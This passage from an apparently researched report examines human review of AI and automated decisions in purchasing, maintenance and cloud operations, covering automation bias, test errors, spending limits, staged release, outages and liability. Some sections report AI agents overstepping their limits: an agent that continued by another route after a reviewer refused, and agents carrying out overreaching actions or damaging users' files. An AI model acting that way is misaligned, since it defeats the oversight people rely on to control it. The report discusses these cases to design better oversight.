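A fleet of 200 helicopters that each fly 1,000 hours a year would need 50 years to rule out a doubling of the failure rate. The fleet would expect only one such failure every five years, so a year without an accident is almost no evidence against a doubling. For the most serious failures of large aircraft, designers aim for a rate of about one per billion flight hours. To support that rate from experience alone, an operator would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft 1,000 years if each flew 3,000 hours a year.

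Railways can learn faster because track fails more often. The United States had 382 reportable track-caused derailments in 2020. At that rate, about four months of national data could rule out a 25% increase, if nothing else affected the number. But on routes with only three such derailments a year, as in the pilot programmes, ruling out even a doubling would take more than three years of the five-year waiver.

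Where accidents are too rare to count, an operator has to count the faults that lead to them. It can keep the old inspection alongside the new monitoring and record every dangerous fault that only the inspection finds. If there are none in 3,000 inspections, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000. Whether that is low enough depends on how often such a fault would cause an accident before the next inspection. Engineers can also dismantle gearbox parts at the end of their service life and check whether the monitoring had detected any wear they find.

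## Designing a review that catches errors

Human approval adds protection only if the reviewer notices wrong decisions, and how often people notice varies widely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that paid software testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands that a coding agent seemed to request. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, reports that security officers at one European airport spotted 88% of the fake weapons and bombs that software had added to their X-ray images. The two tasks are very different, but the officers also had advantages that a firm can copy. They train for the task, and the software keeps testing them and tells them how they did.

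### How a review becomes a formality

Automation bias can affect even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

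Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include assessments where the advice was right, so the rate for wrong advice alone was higher. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of cases and cadets at the US Military Academy in 3.9%.

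The choice of participants may explain part of the variation. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), automation bias was weak or absent when experts did a task from their own job. Many of the studies that found the bias had paid online workers who had no stake in what they were judging. The radiologists don't fit this pattern, perhaps because the system had just been right ten times in a row. A firm should therefore measure automation bias in its own reviewers rather than rely on a published rate.

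Reviewers also miss more errors when errors are rare. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people monitoring more reliable systems detected a smaller share of the failures. A buyer who has approved 400 correct orders has good reason to expect the next one to be correct.

People who have to approve a large number of requests stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests, but this alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. An experiment with 1,053 testers provides stronger evidence. Each tester saw one dangerous command among ordinary requests. Testers stopped about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

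Anthropic sells the automatic alternative, and the testers worked in a practice environment where a mistake could not harm their own projects. People may be more careful with their employer's money. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a similar result. Participants wrote rules for what an agent could do alone and when it had to ask. Under these rules, the agent carried out 148 overreaching actions, and the participants had approved 133 of them when it asked.

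Time pressure did not make the pathology experts accept wrong advice more often, but it made their errors larger. Software may also help least when a reviewer is busiest. In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues analysed how 87 people, mostly chemical engineering students, handled faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. AI advice sped up recovery from two simpler faults but brought no significant improvement in the hardest case, which set off a flood of alarms. Each of the two groups compared had only 21 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Filtering out less important alarms did reduce failures in that case.

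Finally, a reviewer may see too little to judge the decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. An approval screen that shows only a supplier's name and a total also gives the reviewer too little information.

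### Choosing the reviewer and the question

The reviewer should know something relevant to the decision that the AI system doesn't. A yoghurt order might go to someone who knows the promotion calendar, and a pump repair to the technician who last opened the pump. A senior manager without this kind of knowledge can approve the decision but will catch few errors.

The reviewer also needs the authority to refuse a request, and the agent must not be able to get around the refusal. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the practitioner could no longer tell whether it was staying within the limit. Similarly, a purchasing agent might place a refused order with another supplier. The purchasing software should therefore block the purchase from any supplier until the reviewer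 lifts the block.

The review screen should show a question that directs the reviewer to information they can find and the system lacks, such as "Has anything changed this week that would affect yoghurt sales?" Asking "Approve this order?" encourages the reviewer to say yes. For expensive decisions, the reviewer can write down an estimate before seeing the system's figure, because people are more likely to agree with a figure they see first, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi explain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). Writing an estimate takes too long for routine order lines.

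People may also give more attention to one question about a whole plan than to many questions about its steps. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes, compared with 3% of single requests. Some of the difference is probably because a plan is an early draft that people want to change. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that already ask users to approve the plan instead of each step. A buyer could approve a plan to get three quotes for goggles and spend at most $2,000, and ordinary software could then stop any order that departs from it.

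### Showing the evidence and recording overrides

A reviewer who sees only the system's conclusion can do worse than the system alone. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues tested this in 2021 at a Siemens factory in Switzerland (*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, 2024). Workers had about 10 seconds per image to decide whether a circuit board was defective. All saw an AI system's quality score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap highlighting the suspicious part of the board.

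| Who decides | Defects found |
|---|---|
| AI system alone | 92.9% |
| Worker who sees the score | 82.0% |
| Worker who sees the score and the heatmap | 93.0% |

Workers who saw only the score overruled many correct scores. Those who also saw the heatmap knew where to look, so they could check the score against the board in the time they had. They still found no more defects than the AI system did alone. The experiment therefore supports showing reviewers the evidence more than it supports adding a reviewer.

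Besides quotes and past prices, a purchase approval should show the stock on hand, the next best option, what a mistake would cost, and the deadline for cancelling. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly suggests that permission requests show whether an action can be undone. If the system has no delivery date, it should leave the field empty. *FlowExtract* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people notice missing information more easily than a plausible but wrong entry.

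Reviewers should give a reason for each override, but this can discourage them from making one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Tired reviewers will approve if they can do it with one click but have to write a paragraph to refuse. A short menu of reasons, such as "promotion cancelled" and "part already in stock", keeps the effort low. The firm can also ask reviewers to explain a small random share of approvals, so that approving isn't always the easier choice.

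### Inserting test errors

Airport baggage screeners almost never see real threats, so airports insert fake ones. Software projects a stored image of a gun, for example, onto the image of a real bag, then tells the officer whether they caught it. Officers see threats more often as a result, and airports can measure their performance. Under European rules, officers at many airports whose performance falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they can screen bags again.

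Purchasing and maintenance departments can also test reviewers with planted errors. Besides such tests, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers change or reject the AI's proposals. Approving a ten-page contract in two seconds, for example, suggests that the reviewer did not read it.

Officers judged that 34% of a sample of the airport's test images had visible flaws or showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. If reviewers can recognise the tests, a high catch rate is weak evidence that they catch real errors. A firm should therefore base its tests on mistakes its system has made before, such as a price per box entered as a price per item. It should tell staff that tests take place, but not which orders are tests.

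### A month with 50 test errors

Suppose planners review 1,000 purchase orders in a month, and the firm adds 50 orders with known errors. The planners stop 30 of the 50, a catch rate of 60%. With so few tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%. If the planners caught 120 of 200 test errors over four months, the range would narrow to between 53% and 67%. If five planners share the 50 tests, each sees only ten. A planner who catches six could have a true rate anywhere from 31% to 83%, so the firm shouldn't rank or punish planners on such numbers.

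To decide whether to continue, the firm puts the catch rate into the value formula. Suppose 4% of real orders are wrong, catching one saves $200, planners wrongly change 3% of the good orders at a cost of $50 each, and every review costs $5 in time and delay. Reviewing 1,000 orders then costs $5,000, and the wrong changes cost another $1,440.

| Catch rate | Savings from caught errors | Monthly result |
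|---|---|---|
| 46% | $3,680 | −$2,760 |
| 60% | $4,800 | −$1,640 |
| 72% | $5,760 | −$680 |
| 100% | $8,000 | +$1,560 |

The review loses money at every plausible catch rate, because it needs a rate above 80.5% to break even. A perfect reviewer would still gain $1,560, so the firm could first try showing the reviewer better evidence, or reviewing only the orders most likely to be wrong. If only 3% of the orders were wrong, even a perfect reviewer would lose about $460 a month, so the firm could stop reviewing every order without first trying to improve the review.

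The 4% error rate is also an estimate. If it came from an audit that found 16 errors in 400 orders, the true rate could be from 2.5% to 6.4%. At 6%, the review would break even if the planners caught 53% of errors, and they may well catch more. The firm should audit more orders before it ends the review, or drop the review for a random half of orders for several months and compare the losses.

Test errors may also make the planners more alert than they would be in a month without tests, because they raise the number of errors the planners face from 40 to 90. And they can't measure the effect of information that only the planners have, because the firm builds the tests from what it already knows. So before ending the review, the firm should read the planners' reasons for real overrides. If planners often stopped orders because of cancelled promotions, the firm can move the review earlier and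 have someone confirm the promotion calendar before the software calculates the orders.

### Auditing what the reviewers let through

A later audit of approved orders shows what the reviewers missed. The auditor shouldn't know who approved an order or what reason they gave, since this could influence the auditor just as the system's figure influences the reviewer. Here too, the firm should choose the orders to audit at random.

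Auditing a larger share of the expensive orders makes sense, but the firm must then weight the results by the number of orders in each group. Suppose it approves 900 small orders and 100 large ones, audits 45 small and 50 large, and finds one error among the small orders and two among the large. The small orders then contain an estimated 20 errors (900 × 1/45) and the large ones 4 (100 × 2/50), for an overall rate of 2.4%. The unweighted rate, 3 errors in 95 audits, would be 3.2%. The estimate for the small orders depends on a single error, so the firm should combine several months of audits before relying on it.

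### A model as the first reviewer

A second language model can read every decision and send the doubtful ones to a person. In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 that it missed, so the classifier and testers together would have stopped 89.6%. A person's review may add almost nothing if they see the same screen as the model, which is another reason to choose a reviewer who has information the model lacks. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

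Chen and colleagues tested five models as reviewers of another model's restaurant recommendations. The reviewers rarely missed an error but often rejected correct recommendations, especially when they saw a detailed trace of the steps the other model claimed to have taken. The test had 19 tasks, and the reviewers were two versions of Claude Opus and three open-weight models from MiniMax, Google and Alibaba. When customer reviews did not name the restaurant they described, a detailed trace cut misses from 1.4% to 0% but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%.

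For 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong, the trace would prevent 7 misses and add 105 false alarms, so it is worth adding only if a miss costs at least about 15 times as much as a false alarm. Most purchasing systems are wrong far less than half the time. If 5% of recommendations were wrong and the miss and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the trace would prevent less than one miss per 1,000 recommendations and add about 200 false alarms. A miss would then have to cost at least about 285 times as much as a false alarm.

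These rates are averages, and the two Claude models were the only ones that barely changed. Labelling each customer review with the restaurant's name reduced false alarms in every model. The evidence always revealed the error, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would catch an invented quote. It also doesn't show whether a model would share the first model's weaknesses, as happened in Anthropic's office shop.

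The false-alarm rate determines how much work remains for people. Suppose 50 of 1,000 orders are wrong. If the model flags all 50 and also flags 39% of the good orders, a person has to read about 420. With labelled evidence and no trace, Google's model wrongly rejected only 5% of the correct recommendations. At that rate, the person would read about 100 orders, half of them wrong. A firm can't rely on the model's stated confidence to shorten the list further. Alibaba's model gave an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. Someone should also audit a random sample of the orders that the model passes.

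### Keeping reviewers skilled

Review by exception saves time, but it takes away the ordinary decisions people learn from. A planner who sees only lost deliveries and strange spikes in demand may forget what a normal week looks like. Mitchell and colleagues relate this to Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operators are to take over. They also argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities it requires. Much of their recent evidence concerns programming, writing and other office work, so it is uncertain how quickly planners or technicians lose their skills.

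INFORMS's *The Symbiotic Relationship of Humans and AI* (2025) warns that full automation removes people's opportunities to learn. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and having them practise without the software. Herrmann adds that people need feedback and varied tasks, and that firms should avoid leaving them only marginal ones.

Each month, every planner could decide 20 ordinary orders before seeing the system's answers, then compare both sets of decisions with later sales. At five minutes per order and $60 an hour, this costs $100 per planner per month. Technicians could diagnose a machine from its sensor readings before someone opens it. Planners could also alternate between weeks of reviewing exceptions and weeks of placing orders for a few shops themselves.

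Such practice plausibly preserves skill, but nobody yet knows how much is enough in purchasing or maintenance. The practice orders can help a firm find out. If planners' unaided orders get worse from one quarter to the next while the system's do not, the planners need more practice. The firm should also check whether enough planners could still place the orders by hand if the system failed for a week.

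## Letting the system act alone: limits, staged release and undoing

A planner who checks orders one at a time will rarely notice a small error that software repeats in all of them, because each order looks reasonable and only the total is wrong. A firm that lets software act alone therefore needs controls on the combined effect of its decisions. Cloud computing companies have the most experience with this, because their software repairs servers every day without human approval.

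### One small error in 5,000 orders

Suppose a firm's software places 5,000 orders a week, worth $400 each on average, and accepts any quote up to its estimate of a fair price. Market prices then fall by 4%, but the software still bases its estimate on last quarter's prices. Suppliers keep charging the old price, so the firm overpays by about $16 per order, or $80,000 a week.

A manager who approves the orders individually has little chance of noticing. Suppose the prices of good orders vary around a published price index with a standard deviation of 10%. An order that is 4% too expensive then looks like thousands of good ones. The average of many orders varies much less:

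**standard deviation of the average = standard deviation of one order / √(number of orders)**

The average of 100 orders has a standard error of 1%, so an average that is 4% too high stands out. An alarm set at 3% above the index would detect the fault in the first 100 orders about 84% of the time. At 1,000 orders per working day, it would also give a false alarm about once every 15 weeks. If the firm stops ordering as soon as the alarm sounds, it loses about $1,900 on average before it can correct the estimate.

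The alarm needs an outside benchmark. If the firm compares prices with its own recent purchases, a slow drift will raise the benchmark too, and the alarm won't go off. The calculation also assumes that prices vary independently. If a fuel shortage raises them all in the same week, the average will vary more and the firm will get more false alarms.

Even an alarm on total orders can miss a wrong unit. Suppose a yoghurt supplier switches from cases of 12 pots to cases of 16, but the firm's database still says 12. A shop that needs 120 pots orders 10 cases, as it did last week, and receives 160 pots. Across 5,000 such orders, the firm buys 200,000 pots too many, which cost $100,000 at 50 cents each. The software still counts every order as 120 pots, so its totals look right. Someone has to compare the number of pots delivered with the number ordered to find the error.

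### Zillow's house purchases

The American property company Zillow lost hundreds of millions of dollars by overpaying for houses. Its Zillow Offers programme used computer estimates of future selling prices to set its offers for homes, which it then renovated and resold. Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 but sold only 3,032. In November, the company announced that it would close the programme and cut a quarter of its staff.

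Zillow Group reduced the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for. The whole home-buying segment lost $422 million in the quarter, according to Inman (2021). Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy but had presumably already agreed to, since it had stopped signing purchase contracts in October.

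The $304 million comes to about $31,000 for each home bought that quarter. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that Zillow was offering about 7,000 homes to investors for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so the overpayment was around 8%. Houses are hard to value that precisely, so someone approving a single purchase could easily have missed it.

A company that buys homes this way can overpay even if its estimates are right on average, because sellers are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. Suppose it makes 100 offers, half of them $20,000 too high and half $20,000 too low. If sellers accept 60% of the high offers and 20% of the low ones, the company buys 30 homes for too much and 10 for too little, and overpays by an average of $10,000 per home. A sudden rise in the share of accepted offers is therefore an early warning of overpaying, months before the company resells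 the homes.

Zillow also employed people who could adjust the computed prices. Journalists reported in late 2021 that the company had restricted those adjustments that year so it could buy homes faster. Shareholders later alleged in court that managers had raised offers above the computed prices to win more homes. If these claims are true, the losses came partly from management's decisions and not only from the algorithm.

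Zillow changed its explanation. In October, it blamed the pause in buying on a renovation backlog and limited operational capacity, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). In November, chief executive Rich Barton said that home prices were far less predictable than the company had expected. The Philadelphia Inquirer concludes that Zillow misread the market and overpaid. Both problems may have contributed, since a house that waits months for renovation is exposed to price changes for longer.

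Zillow could fully check its estimate of a house's price only after selling the house, and it was buying houses three times as fast as it was selling them. A limit on unsold homes would have slowed its purchases until it had more evidence about its prices. A limit on unused stock would do the same for a firm that buys spare parts faster than it uses them.

### How Microsoft handles failing servers

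Google reports that thousands of its machines go into repair every day without any effort from the engineers who run its services. Speed is one reason not to wait for a person. *Deoxys* (2024) explains that finding the root cause of a server failure can take hours or days, so a cloud company has to act before it knows what is wrong.

Microsoft's Narya system acts even earlier, before a server fails. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes its use in Azure, the company's cloud. Each server runs several virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software for customers to use. Narya combines 51 rules written by experts with a model that predicts whether a server will fail within seven days. One rule flags a server after two internal processor errors in 30 days.

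For a flagged server, Narya can block new virtual machines, move the existing ones elsewhere, restart the operating system, send the server for diagnosis, or do nothing. Engineers originally prescribed one sequence of steps for all flagged servers. Narya instead assigns actions to servers at random and counts how many interruptions customers suffer over the following weeks. Once one action is clearly better, Narya uses it for all servers with that problem. In another mode, it shifts gradually toward the most successful action but keeps trying the others in case conditions change.

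In March 2020, Narya reduced interruptions from the hardware failures it targets by an estimated 26%, compared with the old fixed sequence of actions. Always choosing the best action would have reduced them by 35%. The old sequence was automatic too, so the comparison doesn't show whether human approval would have improved the results.

About 21% of Narya's failure predictions were false alarms, and it predicted only 51% of failures. Microsoft can tolerate false alarms because it can usually move a virtual machine with little disruption. In one case, Microsoft started moving five virtual machines about 11 minutes after predicting a disk failure, and each was unavailable for between 0.1 and 1.6 seconds. The disk later failed a stress test.

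The random trials also tested actions that an expert would probably have approved. One was moving virtual machines off servers that had a particular type of disk error, since 85% of such servers failed within a week. The trial showed no significant benefit at first, mostly because the servers failed too quickly or their disks were already too damaged. A benefit appeared after several months, largely because Narya had also stopped placing new virtual machines on those servers. All 51 attempts to restart the operating system failed, although restarting had looked promising in earlier tests.

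Narya limits how many servers a rule can withdraw from use in one cluster at the same time, and can also limit how quickly the rule acts. These limits matter because a rule can become outdated and suddenly flag many healthy servers, as happened after a firmware update in mid-2020. A separate program detected that surge. Engineers can pause such a rule, and they monitor customers' complaints for harm that Narya doesn't measure.

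Microsoft has since combined Narya's functions with others in a system that began operating in 2024. Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues report in a company blog post, *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, that it reduced reboots by a further 36%, but they don't explain how they measured this. Technicians still do the physical repairs, and the system arranges for spare parts to be ready in advance.

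### When automation removed too much

Google's *Emergency Response* describes what can happen without a limit. During a routine test, the software received two requests to shut down the same small server site. On the second request, it looked up which machines to wipe and got an empty reply. The machine database treated the empty reply as "all machines", and the software queued every machine at all such sites worldwide to have its disks erased.

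Requiring a person to approve each machine's wipe might not have prevented this, because wiping a retired machine is routine. A limit of one site per day would have contained the damage, as would a rule that treats an empty list as an error.

Engineers noticed when the first site went offline, and they switched off all their team's automation as alerts arrived from other sites. Within an hour, they had redirected all traffic to larger sites, which were unaffected and had enough spare capacity. Restoring most of the lost capacity took three days, partly because the reinstallation system couldn't handle thousands of machines at once.

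Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a longer outage in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to software that maintains the internet addresses of a database service many other services depend on. Two copies of a program were updating the addresses at the same time. One checked that its list was current only before it started, then fell behind and replaced a newer list with its old one. The other copy then deleted the old list, which left the service without any addresses.

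The software could not repair this, and people needed more than two and a half hours to restore the addresses. By then, the system that manages AWS's servers had a backlog too large to clear, and AWS had no established procedure for recovering it. Later, automatic health checks took working equipment out of service until engineers disabled that function. The disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. AWS switched off the faulty address software worldwide and announced a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, can remove during such a failure.

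Checks can also go out of date in purchasing. If software checks the stock on Monday but sends the order on Wednesday, somebody may have ordered the same goods on Tuesday. The software should check stock and open orders again immediately before sending the order.

### What factories lack

A cloud company has thousands of similar servers and can move work between them in seconds. Most factories have only a few machines of each kind, and some have a single machine that the whole line depends on. A false alarm that interrupts service to Microsoft's customers for a second could stop production at a factory for a day.

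Data centres can also recover lost data from copies, but a factory cannot recover a spoiled batch of steel that way. Google's automation once wiped all the data in a large storage cluster because it treated an unused first disk as a sign that a machine had no storage set up. Google had up-to-date copies elsewhere.

Factories also have too few failures to test repairs as Microsoft does. Suppose half of the machines with a certain warning break down after the old repair, and a new repair reduces this to 37%, a relative reduction of 26%. A plant would need about 450 warnings, split between the two repairs, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 20 warnings a month, that takes almost two years. Narya's trials had far more cases, and the median trial still took about a month to identify the best action.

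Some equipment meets the conditions, such as pumps with a standby unit. If a plant has 12 interchangeable pumps, needs 9 at peak demand and keeps one in reserve for an unexpected failure, its software can take at most two out of service at once. Pumps that are already broken or that other rules have withdrawn have to count toward this limit. Otherwise, five rules with a limit of two each could stop ten pumps. If the plant needs all 12 pumps, the limit is zero, and the software has to wait for a planned stop or ask a person.

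### Setting spending and supplier limits

A limit on each order stops large mistakes, such as an extra zero. A sensible starting point is twice the largest normal order for each product in the past year. New products have no order history, so a person has to set their limits.

The daily limit should be a little above the total on the busiest normal day. The firm then needs to check how much it could lose:

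**greatest loss = daily limit × days before someone stops the system × share of spending lost**

With a daily limit of $500,000, a fault that starts on Friday evening and goes unnoticed for three days could cost $300,000 if the firm loses 20% of what it spends. If that is too much, the firm can lower the limit at weekends or have someone on call. The limit would not stop the pricing error in the first example, because daily spending stays at $400,000 when it should have fallen to $384,000. The firm therefore also needs an alarm on average prices.

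Spending limits often fail because somebody raises them for a good reason, such as Christmas demand, and forgets to lower them. Every increase should therefore expire automatically. The daily limit should also cover all the firm's purchasing agents together, since ten agents with separate limits could spend ten times as much.

A list of approved suppliers keeps software from paying unknown companies. The firm can start the list with suppliers that have delivered satisfactorily in the past year. The list doesn't protect against a high price from an approved supplier, or against dependence on one company. Software that picks the cheapest supplier for each order may give 90% of the business to one supplier, even though each choice looks sensible. If the firm could not cope with losing that supplier, it should also limit each supplier's share of the business.

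### Releasing gradually and cancelling in time

A firm with 50 shops can limit the damage from a faulty update by trying it in two of them first. If the update makes every order 4% too expensive, and each shop places 100 orders a week, the firm loses $3,200 in the first week instead of $80,000. The 200 orders are also enough to reveal the fault. The trial should last until the goods have arrived and the shops have sold most of them, because surplus stock doesn't show up on the day of the order.

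The trial shops also have to include unusual cases, such as a shop with unusual deliveries or products. Google once tested a new feature thoroughly on a small part of its systems, but the test didn't include a rare setting that caused crashes. A later change that used the setting seemed low-risk, so it got a less thorough trial, and it crashed systems worldwide. A retailer should therefore test small changes too. A gradual release can't prevent faults that develop later, such as a price estimate that slowly becomes outdated, so the alarms have to stay on after the release.

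The cancellation period must be longer than the time it takes to notice a fault. If the firm checks its totals every night, the period must be at least 24 hours plus the time it takes to cancel. If a supplier ships within four hours, the firm can hold routine orders in its own system until the check is complete. Holding orders for urgent parts is impractical, so they need stricter limits on each order.

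A firm that can cancel one order may not be able to cancel 5,000. Suppliers may refuse or charge a fee, and the software may be unable to process so many cancellations. Google discovered only during an outage that its procedure for undoing a change didn't work, because nobody had tried it in a test environment. A firm should practise cancelling a large batch of test orders before it needs to cancel real ones.

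### A stop that people can take over from

Anyone who monitors the system should be able to stop it without a manager's permission, because stopping purchasing unnecessarily for an hour usually does little harm. The stop should also hold orders that are waiting to go out, and it has to work even when the main system is down. During Google's worldwide crash, some engineers lost access to the company network and had to use secure rooms with a backup connection.

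When the system is switched off, people have to do its work. If software places 1,000 orders a day and a planner needs three minutes for each, placing them all by hand takes 50 hours a day. Three planners working seven hours each can handle 420. The firm needs a simpler method for the other 580, such as repeating last week's quantities, and should decide in advance which products get a planner's attention. It also has to keep the supplier contacts and ordering screens that planners need. Google warns that manual controls may disappear as automation takes over.

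When a plant stops its maintenance software, the software's warnings must still reach people. The plant can disable automatic work orders but keep showing the warnings to technicians. It should also keep any automatic shutdown that protects people, because these shutdowns need to work independently of the scheduling software.

### From shadow running to independent action

The table is an example for a retailer with 50 shops, each placing 100 orders a week. A serious error is one that costs more than $200. The thresholds are starting points, and a firm should adjust them to the losses it can accept.

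| Stage | Move forward when | Move back when |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | 600 checked orders contain no serious error | Not applicable |
| Sign-off on every order | Over 1,000 orders, reviewers' changes save less than the reviews cost, and planners have practised a full stop | Reviewers find more than 5 serious errors in 1,000 orders |
| Acts alone in 2 shops | For 8 weeks, waste and stockouts are at most 10% higher than in similar shops | Staff cannot explain an alarm within a day |
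| Acts alone in 10 shops | For 8 more weeks, results stay within the same limit, and 3,000 audited orders contain no serious error | Errors cost more than $2,000 in a week, or staff cannot explain an alarm within a day |
| Acts alone in 45 shops, with sign-off in the other 5 | This is the last stage | Errors cost more than $9,000 in a week, or staff cannot explain an alarm within a day |

Finding no serious errors in 600 orders suggests a serious-error rate below 0.5%, and finding none in 3,000 suggests a rate below 0.1%. Two shops are too few to show a small difference in waste, so that stage mainly helps catch large faults while only those shops are affected. The five shops that keep the sign-off provide a comparison and give planners regular practice.

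A person should decide when the system moves to the next stage, but the software should return to an earlier stage automatically when it exceeds a limit. If the fault could affect every shop, as a wrong case size would, the firm should stop automatic orders for that product everywhere. After any change to the model, an agent's instructions or the source of the supplier data, the firm should start the new version in two shops while the others keep the old one. If an outside company can replace an agent's language model without notice, the firm cannot introduce the change in stages, so it should ask for a fixed version.

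A plant with 20 warnings a month would need two and a half years to check 600 of them. It can let the software act alone sooner on actions that do little harm, such as booking inspections. If the plant has checked 60 inspection orders and found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 5%. That may be acceptable for an $80 inspection if the software can book only a few each week.

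## Who answers for a decision the system made

A firm usually has to pay for goods its software orders, even if no employee approved the order. The law on this point is fairly settled. It is less clear who pays when a decision injures somebody, and who inside the firm should have prevented it.

### Four questions about one bad order

Suppose a factory's AI agent orders 2,000 pairs of safety goggles instead of 200. It picks a model with weak lenses, and a splinter breaks through one and injures a worker. Does the factory have to pay for all 2,000 pairs? Who compensates the worker? Who at the factory was responsible for the agent's limits? Can anyone find out why the agent ordered 2,000?

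The answers may involve different people. The factory may owe the supplier the full price, the maker of the goggles may owe the worker compensation, and the purchasing manager who set no limit on quantities may have to explain that omission to the directors. A clerk's signature on the order would hardly change who pays. If nobody kept the agent's messages, the last question can't be answered and the other three are harder to settle.

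### Why an unread order binds the firm

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts model rules for international trade, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. Under the model law, a court may not reject a contract solely because no person reviewed it (UNCITRAL, 2025). The parties can agree on who an automated system's actions are attributed to. Otherwise, they are attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For the goggles, all three point to the factory, even if a software company runs the agent on its own servers. This holds even though the factory did not expect the order.

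The guide starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of what its automated system does. But under an optional article, the other party cannot rely on an action if the business could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, this. A supplier that has sold the factory 200 pairs every quarter for five years should probably have questioned an order for 2,000, so the factory may not be bound by it. A new supplier could hold the factory to the contract. The factory may also lose this protection if its agent has multiplied quantities by ten before, because it could then have expected the error. It would be bound by a price 4% too high in any case, since few suppliers would recognise that as a mistake.

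American law has had similar rules for about 25 years. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). West Virginia's version of the relevant section, *Automated transaction*, provides that two programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs did. The law firm Proskauer points out that the act applies only if both parties have agreed to deal electronically.

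The E-SIGN Act, a federal statute of 2000, also protects contracts formed by programs, but only if, as the technology company TinyFish points out, the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The statute does not define when an action is attributable. Attribution should rarely be in doubt for a firm's own purchasing agent, but it could be if an employee connects an agent to the ordering system without permission.

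Firms have had little success disclaiming responsibility for what their software does. Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot, which had misinformed a customer about a discount, was a separate legal entity. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay (*Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, The Business Times).

Secret spending limits may not protect the firm either. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies the law of agency to customer-service bots and distinguishes what a firm allowed a bot to do from what it led customers to believe the bot could do. By the same reasoning, a factory whose agent writes to suppliers from the purchasing department's address may have to honour a $9,000 order even if the agent's limit was $2,000. The factory could instead tell all its suppliers in advance that no order above $5,000 is valid until a named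 employee confirms it. This rule would not reveal the budget for any particular purchase.

### A trade at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned trades that software made at an absurd price. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that collected prices from other exchanges. The program stopped working properly, few orders were left on the exchange, and Quoine's software wrongly flagged two customers as unable to cover their loans. It then automatically bought the cryptocurrency ether for them at the best price available. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software was programmed to offer ether at 10 bitcoin each whenever it lacked market data, when the going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

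B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the 13 trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. The court held that Quoine had broken their contract. Quoine had posted a notice on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the judges found that none of its terms gave it the right to do so.

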